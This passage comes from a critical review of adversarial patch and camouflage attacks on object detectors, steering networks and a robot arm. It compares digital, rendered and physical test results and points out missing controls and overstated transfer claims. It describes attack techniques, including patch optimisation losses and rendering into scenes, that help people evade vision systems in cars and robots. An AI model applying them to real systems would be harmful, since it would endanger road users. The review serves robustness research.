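A screen is an imperfect substitute for print. It produces its own light, so shadows hardly darken it, and it stays flat. It can also show colours that a printer can't, which is why the researchers left the printability score out of their optimisation. Their protocol is good for comparing patterns, but it is a weaker guide to how often a printed one would work on clothing.

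The researchers then tested the patches on real people, who shifted and rotated the patches and stretched out their limbs. A shifted or rotated patch failed to hide the person in most positions. The paper is unusual in showing these failures next to its successes. No two people or frames matched exactly, so the researchers did not compare the two patches' scores.

### Reports of strong transfer

*AdvReal* describes a method for designing clothing patterns that combines ordinary photographs with computer models of a dressed person, including folds in the cloth and changes in light. The researchers printed fourteen copies of each pattern on a top and a pair of trousers. In the abstract, they report a 70% success rate for the method against the detector YOLOv12 "in physical scenarios", compared with 22% and 20% for two older methods. But all three rates come from the paper's table of digital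 results, for which software put the patterns on computer-generated people.

The physical tests used another detector, YOLOv5. The researchers took 111 photographs per pattern, about 37 at each of three distances. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer in two kinds of light.

| Pattern | 2 m, good light | 3 m, good light | 4 m, good light | 2 m, poor light | 3 m, poor light | 4 m, poor light |
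|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvReal, designed on YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 34% |
| T-SEA | 84% | 94% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| AdvPatch | 81% | 35% | 27% | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| NatPatch | 65% | 14% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The AdvReal pattern averages a 90% success rate in the physical test in good light, compared with 74% against the same detector in the digital test. The transfer gap therefore appears to be negative. The digital tests included white, grey and random-noise clothing as controls, which the detector missed in 3% to 5% of cases, but the tables of physical results include no such controls.

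NatPatch, a method that aims for natural-looking patterns, can partly stand in for a plain shirt as a control because it barely works. At 4 m in good light, the detector found the wearer of the NatPatch clothes every time and missed the wearer of the AdvReal clothes 97% of the time. Patterned clothing alone can't explain that difference, so the evidence for a real effect at this distance is strong, even though the 37 photographs show only a few scenes and so aren't 37 independent trials. The evidence at 2 m in good light is much weaker, because even NatPatch succeeded 65% of the time. The person may have been so close that the detector drew a poor box, which the researchers also count as a success, but that doesn't fit NatPatch's success rate of only 3% at the same distance in poor light. Photographs of a person in a plain shirt would have shown whether the detector also fails at 2 m without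 a printed pattern.

The version of AdvReal designed on YOLOv2 fell to 34% at 4 m in poor light, although the paper concludes that its patterns are robust to distance and light. T-SEA, an older method, stayed above 80% in all six conditions, and a version of AdvReal designed on Faster R-CNN stayed at or above 92%. The distances are also short for a paper about self-driving cars, since a car at 50 km/h covers 4 m in 0.3 seconds. In a separate test, the researchers filmed people turning through a full circle, with ten videos against different backgrounds for each pattern. This test is more convincing because varying the background makes the results less likely to depend on one favorable scene. The patterns worked best from the front and back and less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the print and more of the face and hands.

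Zhu and colleagues make the other confident claim, that their method, AdvAD, has strong digital-to-physical transferability and consistently high success rates in the real world. They tested it extensively in digital form, on two datasets and three detectors, with three kinds of plain patch as controls, but their only evidence for the printed patches is the set of example pictures mentioned earlier. The pictures prove that the attack can work in front of a camera, but they can't show how often it works or how much of the effect comes from simply covering part of the object.

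Even when a paper gives both digital and physical success rates, the two may not be comparable. *DAP* (Guesmi, 2024) tests a patch designed to survive creases in clothing. It reports success rates of up to 82% digitally, against the detector YOLOv7, and 65% physically, against YOLOv3-tiny, a much smaller model inside a smart camera. The 17-point difference therefore combines the effect of printing with the effect of changing the detector.

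The table sets the physical evidence side by side.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Control in the physical test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three cars at two sites, 5,783 frames with patches | Uncovered cars | Scores fell by 25% to 80% |
| *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* | Six cardboard figures, 2 to 9 m | Blank screen and random noise | Scores usually fell, but unevenly |
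| *AdvReal* | About 37 photographs per pattern and distance, 2 to 4 m | None | 34% to 97% success for the version designed on YOLOv2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Example pictures | Scenes without the patch | No rate |

The study with the best controls has the most cautious conclusions. Four studies are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in target and patch. But the claims of strong transfer are not based on larger or better-controlled physical tests.

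### One patch, several cameras

All these results depend on the camera as well as the patch, and most studies use only one or two cameras. Wei and colleagues argue that ignoring the camera makes physical attacks unstable and hard to reproduce.

To test this with real devices, they photographed the same printed patches with two cameras and four smartphones. They controlled the scene so that differences between the pictures would come from the devices, and compared their patch with T-SEA. They report that their patch, optimised against a varying simulation of a camera's processor, hid people in pictures from all six devices.

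This design separates the camera's effect from that of the print and the light, which a test with one camera can't do. If a patch fails on one phone and works on the other five, the pattern has survived printing and the phone's processing is the likely cause. If it fails on all six, the problem lies in the print or the light. Similarly, filming both sites with both cameras in the aerial tests might have shown whether the camera contributed to the weak results in the car park. Six phones are still a small sample of the cameras in use, so a patch that works on all of them may fail on other devices.

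### Two ideas that did not work

Researchers rarely publish accounts of physical attacks that failed outright. Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap* is an exception. It describes two approaches that failed before the work led to a published paper, although it is an undated blog post from a company that names such attacks as one of its specialities.

The author first tried to hide a person from a detector with squares of duct tape in seven colours. The author wrote a program that placed simulated squares, each 2 inches wide, at fixed points on the body in a photograph, and kept adding the most useful ones until the detector no longer found the person. The author then taped the design onto real clothes, using about 70 squares, and the detector found the person again. The simulated squares had all faced the camera without shadows, whereas the real tape followed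 the curves of the body and caught the light unevenly.

The second idea was to cover cardboard and face masks with the tape, because stiff objects might keep facing the camera. These objects did not stay in place well enough, and the errors in angle and lighting again made the attack fail.

The post has photographs but no success rates, and the author didn't test the two explanations separately, for instance by taping the same squares to a flat board in even light. The method may be another cause. The author wanted to use as little tape as possible, and the program stopped as soon as the detector no longer found the simulated person. If a design only just crosses the threshold, almost any loss of contrast or change of angle could make the detector find the person again. Running the program until the detector's score was far below the threshold would have used more tape, but it would have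 shown whether the simulation was wrong or the design merely had too little margin.

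## Patches rendered into real photographs and reconstructed scenes

Several groups have looked for a middle ground between physical tests and simulators that uses real scenes but is easy to repeat. Some share photographs of printed patches, some render new patches into real photographs, and others rebuild a real scene from photographs so that a virtual camera can move through it.

### Photographs of printed patches

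*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers made a round and a square patch for each combination of ten object types and three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). Twenty volunteers each photographed three patches in at least five public places, varying the distance, angle and light.

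The researchers also pasted each patch into 15 photographs from COCO. They counted a targeted success when the detector reported the intended object, with a confidence above 30%, in a box that overlapped the patch. On the detectors the patches were designed for, the targeted success rate fell from 50% for pasted patches to 17% for photographed ones with Faster R-CNN, from 23% to 6% with SSD, and from 39% to 3% with RetinaNet.

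Much of this apparent transfer gap comes from differences in patch size. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones usually filled about 2%. Braunegg and colleagues also give success rates for small, medium and large patches, which can be used to estimate how the pasted patches would have done with the same mix of sizes as the photographed ones.

| Detector | Pasted, as published | Pasted, with the photographs' mix of sizes | Photographed |
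|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% | 3% |

After this adjustment, there is no consistent gap. The adjustment is incomplete, because "small" covers everything below 10% of the image, and the small photographed patches were mostly smaller than the small pasted ones. The adjusted rates are also rough, since they depend mainly on about 100 pasted images per detector, and the attack succeeded on only three to seven of those. Even so, the original figures can't be taken as a measure of how much effectiveness a patch loses when it is printed and photographed.

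The rate of untargeted successes, where the detector reports any object in the patch's place, fell by about half or more from pasted to photographed patches, even after the same adjustment. For Faster R-CNN, the adjusted rate fell from 80% to 43%. This measure is hard to interpret without a plain card as a control. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so the shape of the card probably caused some of the detections. COCO photographs also contain many real objects, and a box around one of these can overlap a pasted patch.

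Braunegg and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop a patch digitally and have some confidence that it will work in the real world. Their results support this only moderately. Across the nine combinations of patch design and detector, the Spearman correlation between targeted rates in digital tests and in photographs is about 0.64. Patches designed for SSD, for example, fooled Faster R-CNN more often in photographs (14%) than in digital tests (8%).

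They also trained detectors to find patches, using only pasted examples, and tested them on the photographs. The best detector reached an average precision of 94%, but so did one trained on patches of random noise. Both had also learned to detect ordinary objects. The detectors therefore probably found the patches in the photographs by spotting a colourful card, which would be little use against a patch that blends in.

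Researchers can run any new detector on the APRICOT photographs, and *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches. But the patches in the photographs are fixed, so a newer detector that they don't fool may still be vulnerable to a patch designed for it.

### Patches rendered onto real road signs

*REAP* (2022), a benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, lets researchers test patches on existing photographs. It contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street images from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of photographs from around the world. For each sign, the benchmark stores the information needed to draw any patch onto the sign at the right angle and brightness.

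Software finds the sign's angle by tracing its outline, fitting an ellipse or a polygon to the outline, and picking four reference points. These points determine how a flat square on the sign would appear in the photograph. Triangular signs have only three corners, so the software uses a simpler transformation for them. The researchers checked all the results by eye and corrected the errors.

For the lighting, the software compares the brightness of the real sign with that of a clean drawing of the same sign. It then changes every pixel value $P$ of the patch to

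$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta .$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Black parts of the patch become 0.2 and white parts 0.6, so the patch keeps only 40% of its original contrast. If $X$ is the photograph, $M$ the mask that marks the patch's area, and $t$ the change of perspective, the finished image is

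$$X' = t(M)\odot t(P_{\text{relit}}) + \big(1-t(M)\big)\odot X ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask selects the patch inside its area and the original photograph everywhere else.

Patch sizes are in inches, based on standard US sign dimensions. This is more realistic than having every patch cover the same share of its sign, but it is approximate because the photographs come from many countries and the same sign often exists in several sizes.

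To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. They then rendered the patch onto the clean photographs and compared the results with the photographs of the printed patch. The typical error in pixel values was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rendered patches therefore look roughly right, but the test didn't measure whether detectors respond the same way to the real and rendered versions. The rendering uses one brightness correction for the whole patch, so it can't reproduce a shadow that falls across part of it.

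### What REAP found

The main tests assume the attacker has full access to the detector. The attacker computes one patch for each type of sign from five photographs, and the researchers test it on the rest. The tests cover three detectors and adversarially trained versions of each, whose training included attacked images with the correct labels. The table shows the average share of signs that each detector missed or misclassified.

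| Detector | No patch | 10 × 10 inches | 10 × 20 inches | Two of 10 × 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

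Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work suggested. The results for the smallest patch support this, since it raised the error rate of the undefended detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points, but the largest patch raised it by 46 to 54 points. Hingun and colleagues argue that such large patches are easy to notice, and that earlier stop-sign attacks succeeded so often because they used patches of about this size. The largest patch may also work partly by covering the sign. Its two 10-by-20-inch sheets cover about 72% of the standard square sign, so blank paper might hide the sign from the detectors too. The main results don't include a blank or random patch to test this.

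Adversarial training helped a lot, except for YOLOF with the largest patch. DINO even did better with patches than without them. The researchers suspect DINO overfitted to the patches in its training data. For example, it may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, which would help on this benchmark but could cause false detections elsewhere.

Hingun and colleagues followed up their surprising results with stronger attacks, including a separate patch for every individual sign. These tests used REAP-S, a simpler version of the benchmark that sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The attack success rate, which counts only signs that the detector had recognised without the patch, rose from 5.1% to 16.0% for the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% for DINO. They call the rate for individual patches an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve,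 but it is better seen as the best result so far, because the search for each patch ran for only 100 steps and a better search might have found a stronger pattern. They say their conclusion needs more research.

### Whether simpler digital tests predicted these results

Hingun and colleagues also ran a simpler type of test common in earlier papers. They put the patch on a clean drawing of a sign, rotated it by up to 15 degrees, and pasted it at a random position in a street photograph. They adjusted the detection thresholds so that each detector missed about as many clean signs in this test as in REAP-S. The table compares the attack success rates for the smallest patch.

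| Detector | Simple digital test | REAP-S |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The simple test gave much higher attack success rates than REAP-S for every detector. On the simple test, the adversarially trained YOLOF looked as vulnerable as the undefended Faster R-CNN, but on REAP-S attacks against it succeeded only a third as often. A laboratory using only the simple test could have rejected a useful defence.

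The researchers go further and say there is no clear relationship between the two sets of success rates, but their own figures for the groups of signs don't support this. For both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, the Spearman correlation between the simple test and REAP-S is about 0.85. The simple test correctly identifies the signs hardest to attack, such as large diamonds and upside-down triangles. It is much less useful for the others because its rates reach their maximum. In the simple test, the patches fooled YOLOF every time on seven of the 11 groups, but on REAP-S the rates for those seven ranged from 25% to 89%.

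Even the high correlation could come mostly from sign size, because a 10-inch patch covers more of a small sign than of a large one in both tests. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the simple test can predict which of two attacks on the same sign works better.

Lighting explains part of the difference between the tests. Without the brightness correction, the attack success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the perspective had less effect. This result and the finding in *AdvScene*, described earlier, that geometric changes matter most can both hold. *AdvScene* compared random changes to include when designing a patch, and its test scenes had fixed lighting, whereas REAP measures how attack success changes when the test itself leaves out a real effect.

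### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

REAP shows each patch only from the position where the photograph was taken. Yuan and Zhang's *AdvScene*, published in May 2026, reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions to study how a patch's effect changes as the camera moves.

They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, a direction in which it is stretched, a colour and an opacity. Its density at a point $\mathbf{x}$ is

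$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)\big),$$

which is 1 at the centre $\boldsymbol\mu$ and fades towards 0 further away, at a rate that depends on the shape matrix $\Sigma$. The software starts from ordinary photographs taken from many sides and works out where the camera was for each one. It then adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the photographs. To draw the scene from a new position, it projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. A blob that is 70% opaque supplies 70% of a pixel's colour and lets 30% through from behind.

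Adding a patch to such a scene is difficult because the attacker's software produces only one attacked picture, called the anchor view. Many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that picture. A layer floating in front of a road sign, for instance, would look right from the anchor position and drift off the sign as soon as the camera moved. Yuan and Zhang prevent this in several steps:

1. They keep the blobs that already form the object's surface under the patch, and change only their colour and opacity.
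2. They fit a flat plane to that surface and place many small new blobs on it, because the original ones are too coarse to show the fine pattern.
3. They adjust the blobs until the anchor view matches the attacked picture inside the patch and the clean scene outside it.
4. They check the scene from other positions and penalise any change outside the area where the patch should appear.
5. After each adjustment, they limit how far the new blobs can move along the surface or away from it.

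Leaving out the new blobs raised the error in the patch's appearance from 0.127 to 0.333. Removing the limits on movement made the patch match the anchor view slightly better but raised the depth error in other views from 0.124 to 0.135. These tests measure how accurately the patch is drawn and placed, not whether it still fools the model.

The result is a scene in which the patch stays fixed and the camera can move freely. Yuan and Zhang define the patch's operational envelope as the set of viewing conditions in which the attack works:

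$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}.$$

Each $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds there and 0 otherwise. Researchers estimate the envelope by rendering many views and calculating the success rate for each range of distance and angle. Two patches that both succeed in half of all views can have very different envelopes. One may work only close up and the other only from straight ahead, which matters if a car has to read the sign from 30 m away.

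### Checking the reconstructions against printed patches

Yuan and Zhang tested the method on three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four everyday objects (a binder, an envelope, a book and a laptop). For each object, they computed a patch meant to make an image classifier give a particular wrong label, and added it to the reconstructed scene. They also printed the patch, attached it to the real object, and took an average of about 305 photographs per object from many positions. They rendered the reconstruction from the same positions. As a baseline, they used the pasted patch described earlier, a flat overlay warped to fit each view.

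Over all views, the printed patches succeeded 45.26% of the time. *AdvScene* predicted 45.96% and the flat overlay 51.72%. The paper's consistency score, defined earlier, is therefore 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlay. The results for different distances and angles are less favorable than these high overall scores.

| Distance | Angle from face-on | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay | AdvScene error | Overlay error |
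|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% | −4.0 | −12.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% | +1.5 | +27.4 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% | −0.2 | +59.7 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% | +3.0 | −16.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% | +4.4 | −1.8 |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% | −5.3 | −11.3 |
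| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% | +17.5 | −10.8 |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% | +14.6 | −11.9 |

The unweighted mean absolute error across rows is about 6 points for AdvScene and 19 for the overlay. The overlay's overall score doesn't reflect the size of its errors because they partly cancel. It greatly overestimates the attack in two rows and underestimates it in the other six.

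AdvScene was much more accurate than the overlay within 3 m. Beyond that, it overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, and the overlay was more accurate. Yuan and Zhang think small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels.

At viewing angles of 45° or more, the printed patches succeeded 0.19% of the time within 1 m but 66.89% of the time between 1 and 3 m, the highest real rate in the table. The low rate is hard to explain by viewing angle alone, but the mix of objects may differ between the rows. For example, if most of the close, oblique photographs showed one object whose patch worked poorly, the 0.19% would describe that object rather than oblique views in general. Success rates for each object would show whether this happened.

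The consistency score is also based only on totals, even though every rendering has a matching photograph. With overall rates of 45.26% and 45.96%, the rendering and the photograph could have the same outcome in anywhere from 9% to 99% of pairs. The separate rows rule out the lowest values, but counting the pairs with matching outcomes would have been a stronger test.

The overlay may also be a weak example of its kind. Yuan and Zhang say it failed in oblique views because the patch still looked as if it were seen from the front. REAP's method fits the patch to reference points on the object, which should avoid at least part of this problem, but Yuan and Zhang didn't include it in the comparison.

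### Where patches work in larger sets of scenes

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from all sides, and 28 Waymo driving scenes that contain traffic signs. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene by changing nine camera settings one at a time.

Patches designed to produce a specific wrong label worked best near the anchor view and failed quickly as the camera moved away. Patches designed to cause any error, or to hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference because the patch kept its shape and size. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and oblique angles.

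The envelope was asymmetric in the driving scenes because a car passes a sign on one side, so the sign becomes more oblique when the camera moves one way and less oblique when it moves the other. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR failed under different conditions from each other with the same camera movements.

Patches depended strongly on the scene they were designed for. When Yuan and Zhang computed a patch for a book in one scene and put it on a book in another, it produced the intended label hardly more often than no patch. They tested transfer between scenes only for patches aimed at a particular label, which are the hardest kind to transfer.

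These wider results are less certain than the first test might suggest. That test used only one classifier, the same Vision Transformer used to design the patches, so it doesn't show that the reconstructions predict how other classifiers or detectors behave. The driving results are the least certain, because cars normally detect road signs from well beyond 3 m, where *AdvScene* overestimated attack success. The tests also changed one setting at a time, which leaves out most combinations, such as a sign that is both distant and viewed at an angle. The scenes are static, with no motion blur or changes in weather or lighting.

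### Reconstructions that allow the light to change

No independent group seems to have repeated the AdvScene tests yet. Other papers, including *ComplicitSplat* (2025), use Gaussian splatting to design attacks rather than to measure them. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design camouflage that covers a whole car. Ordinary splatting stores the light in a scene as part of each blob's colour, which can change with the viewing direction. An optimiser can therefore give the same spot on the car different colours from different angles, which nobody could print. *R-PGA* separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it, so the car has one fixed pattern that can be tested under different lighting.

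The researchers compared their pattern with earlier ones on a simulated car in CARLA. They also printed several of the patterns as stickers for a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each. The table shows the YOLOv3 detector's average precision and the fraction of its original precision that each pattern removed.

| Pattern | Average precision in CARLA | Average precision on the model car | Share removed in CARLA | Share removed on the model car |
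|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 91.3% | – | – |
| R-PGA | 2.3% | 28.4% | 96% | 69% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2% | 34.5% | 79% | 62% |
| GCAC | 12.1% | 56.2% | 77% | 38% |
| GRAC | 15.2% | 62.7% | 71% | 31% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 32.8% | 63% | 64% |
| DTA | 34.6% | 83.3% | 34% | 9% |

R-PGA came first in both tests, but ACTIVE rose from fifth in CARLA to second on the model car. Lou and colleagues nevertheless name RAUCA-E2E as the best competitor in the physical test and report that R-PGA led it by 6.1 points, although R-PGA led ACTIVE by only 4.4 points.

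The drop from 96% to 69% doesn't isolate the transfer gap, because the test conditions differ. The CARLA images include fog, darkness and views from directly above, and even the unpainted car was much harder to detect there, while the photographs show the model car from two heights at distances of 20 to 50 cm. For a fair comparison with the older methods, Lou and colleagues reconstructed a CARLA car rather than a real one for the simulated tests, so those tests don't show how well the method works on a real scene. A test with printed patterns and matched camera positions, like the one for AdvScene but under several kinds of light, would show whether separating colour from lighting makes the predictions more accurate.

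## Simulators paired with a physical test track or robot

A test on still images shows whether a model misreads them. In a closed-loop test, where the model's output affects what it sees next, a small error can grow into a crash, or disappear once the attacked object leaves the camera's view. A few groups have tested attacks both in a simulator and on a physical car or robot, although some of their "physical" results don't involve a moving machine.

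### A model car and its Unity copy

Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, an open-source model car, on an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They rebuilt the track and the room in the Unity game engine and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one. They trained each of three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, once for the real track and once for the simulated one, on 30 laps of human driving. Before any attack, all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track, so the baseline failure rate was probably below about 7% on both tracks.

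The attack was a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern added to every camera frame to push the steering to one side. The method looks for the smallest pattern that reverses the sign of the steering angle across the network's training images. The researchers used each pattern at its computed strength and at double strength. At each strength, they ran two laps with the attack on throughout, one pushing left and one pushing right, and four laps with it on only near one of the track's four curves, one lap per curve. That makes 12 laps per network in each world, or 72 in total.

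Software added the patterns on both the simulated and the real car, and the researchers computed separate patterns for each. The results therefore measure how well the method works in each setting, not whether a pattern made in simulation works on a real car. The 36 pairs of laps appear to use only six pairs of patterns, one for each combination of two steering directions and three networks.

| Network | Failed laps, simulated car | Failed laps, physical car | Pairs equally severe | Pairs worse in simulation |
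|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 | 8 |

The figures for Epoch come from two tables in the paper that seem inconsistent. Of the 12 pairs of simulated and physical laps, only two differ in whether the car failed, but eight differ in severity. In six of those eight, both cars failed, but the simulated one left the track earlier in the lap and so got a higher severity score. The paper's percentages for Epoch look like a misprint, since it lists 4 and 8 of the 12 pairs as 8% and 4% instead of 33% and 67%.

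Most of the overall gap comes from Chauffeur, which accounts for eight of the ten laps that failed only in simulation. With ordinary image noise instead of an attack, the physical Chauffeur failed in 12 of 20 laps, as often as the simulated one, so it wasn't steadier in general. The attack pattern computed for it may have been weak, since a method that looks for the smallest sufficient change can produce patterns of different sizes for two networks. Chance differences in training could also matter, because there was only one training run in simulation and one in the physical world.

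Random noise made the other two networks fail in most laps. Epoch failed in 18 of 20 laps in both the simulated and the physical tests, and DAVE-2 failed in 15 simulated and 13 physical laps. A random pattern as strong as the attack might therefore have caused many of the same failures, but the noise and the attack weren't matched in strength, so it's unclear from these figures how many.

Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test for adversarial attacks in simulation alone, because no attack did more damage on the physical car than in simulation. Six pairs of patterns are too few to support that conclusion. The evidence also covers only attackers who can change the camera feed, not those who place an object beside the track.

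### Ordinary image faults went the other way

The same study also used software to add 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, this gives 285 pairs of laps, far more than for the attacks. The table sums the published results for the three networks.

| Corruption | Failed laps, simulated car | Failed laps, physical car |
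|---|---|---|
| Noise | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 72% | 83% |
| Weather | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 60% | 84% |
| Reduced resolution | 33% | 22% |
| All | 69% | 72% |

Stocco and colleagues report that corruptions cause more failures in the real world, but the overall difference is only 3 percentage points, and the Epoch driving model failed slightly less often on the physical track. The difference in severity is much clearer. The simulated car left the track without recovering in 53% of laps, compared with 67% for the physical car. Of the laps in which the car left the track, the simulated car recovered in 23% and the physical one in 7%.

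A test on recorded images can't reveal this difference, because it arises after the network has produced its steering angle. The physical car's wheels respond to the prediction after a delay, and friction and battery voltage affect the motion. Without any corruption, the networks' steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the simulator and on the physical car, yet the physical car followed a less smooth path. An attack could therefore disturb a network less on real images and still cause a worse accident, because a real vehicle has more trouble recovering.

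The physical car also failed in 25 of the 86 configurations (29%) in which the simulated car completed its lap. To decide which of these tests to repeat on the track, the researchers used the network's uncertainty, which they measured by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much its steering varied. Repeating only the 42 tests with high uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures and avoided more than half the physical tests. The four missed cases are 16% of the failures, but the paper reports 5% because it divides by all 86 configurations.

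### A simulated dataset without a physical twin

The dataset tool by Liu and colleagues has no physical counterpart. They built it for GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. A researcher writes a configuration file that sets the weather, traffic, pedestrians and sensors. CARLA then produces colour images, depth images and labels. The simulated camera can stand still, move in a straight line, rotate or shake.

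In one demonstration, an adversarial pattern on a simulated Tesla Model 3 caused the classifier to label the car an orange. In another, a patch on a wall disrupted the tracking of a child walking past. A patch optimised on a single video worked only for that video, while one optimised on ten varied videos worked best, which shows that a patch can become less dependent on one simulated scene. Nobody painted a real car or printed the patch, so these results don't show whether the attacks work outside the simulator.

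The configuration files record the position of every object and camera, so a physical comparison would be fairly easy to set up. A team could print the wall patch, film a person walking past it from the recorded camera position, and run the same tracking model on the simulated and real videos.

### Adversarial objects in front of a robot arm

The clearest side-by-side figures come from a robot arm experiment in *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movements. The camera was on the robot's wrist, so the view changed whenever the arm moved. The policy's task was to reach a target such as a soup can. The researchers placed a second object nearby and covered it with a pattern meant to draw the gripper towards it.

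To compute the pattern, they let the policy run for a few steps in a simulator and scored each intended movement with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pose}} = 1-\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{grip}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{obj}}}{\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{grip}}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{obj}}\|}+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{p}_{\text{obj}}-\mathbf{p}_{\text{next}}\| .$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_{\text{grip}}$ is the direction the gripper would point after the movement, and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{obj}}$ is the direction from the gripper's new position $\mathbf{p}_{\text{next}}$ to the adversarial object at $\mathbf{p}_{\text{obj}}$. The score is low when the gripper points at the object and is close to it. The optimisation changes the pattern to lower this score. A second term rewards patterns that make the object, rather than the real target, influence the policy's output.

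The full method, which draws the robot towards the object, made the robot fail to reach its target in 82% of simulated runs, compared with 15% for a pattern that only pushed the policy's movements away from the correct ones. With the second pattern, the wrong movements often took the object out of the camera's view, and the policy then recovered. A test on single images would not have shown this, because it would have counted each wrong movement as a success for the attack.

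The object's shape and the order of the optimisation also mattered. Averaged over all viewing angles, the patterned object attracted the gripper in 58% of simulated runs and a flat patch in 40%. Beyond 60 degrees from face-on, the object attracted the gripper more than twice as often as the patch, since a flat patch looks very narrow from the side. Optimising for distant views first and close ones later gave a failure rate of 82%, compared with 75% for mixing all distances from the start and 69% for the reverse order.

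For the physical tests, Lee and colleagues used a Fetch robot in two settings. The target was a soup can in setting A and a cube in setting B. They tested a patterned cube and a patterned cylinder in each setting, with 30 trials per shape and setting (five gripper starting positions times six object positions).

| Setting and object | Went to the object, simulation | Went to the object, robot | Missed the target, simulation | Missed the target, robot |
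|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 72% | 60% | 81% | 73% |
| A, cylinder | 76% | 73% | 85% | 77% |
| B, cube | 73% | 50% | 83% | 60% |
| B, cylinder | 75% | 53% | 85% | 63% |

On average, the robot went to the object in 74% of simulated runs and 59% of physical ones, so the attack kept about 80% of its simulated success rate. The difference in setting A is small enough that it could be due to chance. In setting B, the robot went to the object in 31 of 60 physical trials (95% interval 39% to 64%), and the simulated rate of 74% is well above that range.

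Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to lighting, shadows and printing quality. These causes are plausible, but they explain the much larger loss in setting B only if the light or the prints were worse there. The target and the rest of the scene also differed between the settings. Testing both targets in the same place, under the same light, would separate these possibilities.

The table also doesn't include the real robot's failure rate without an attack, so some misses may be ordinary errors. The robot is less likely to go to the wrong object by accident, but in setting B the target was itself a cube, so the robot might have gone to even an unpatterned cube. Thirty trials with an unpatterned copy of each object would have provided a control.

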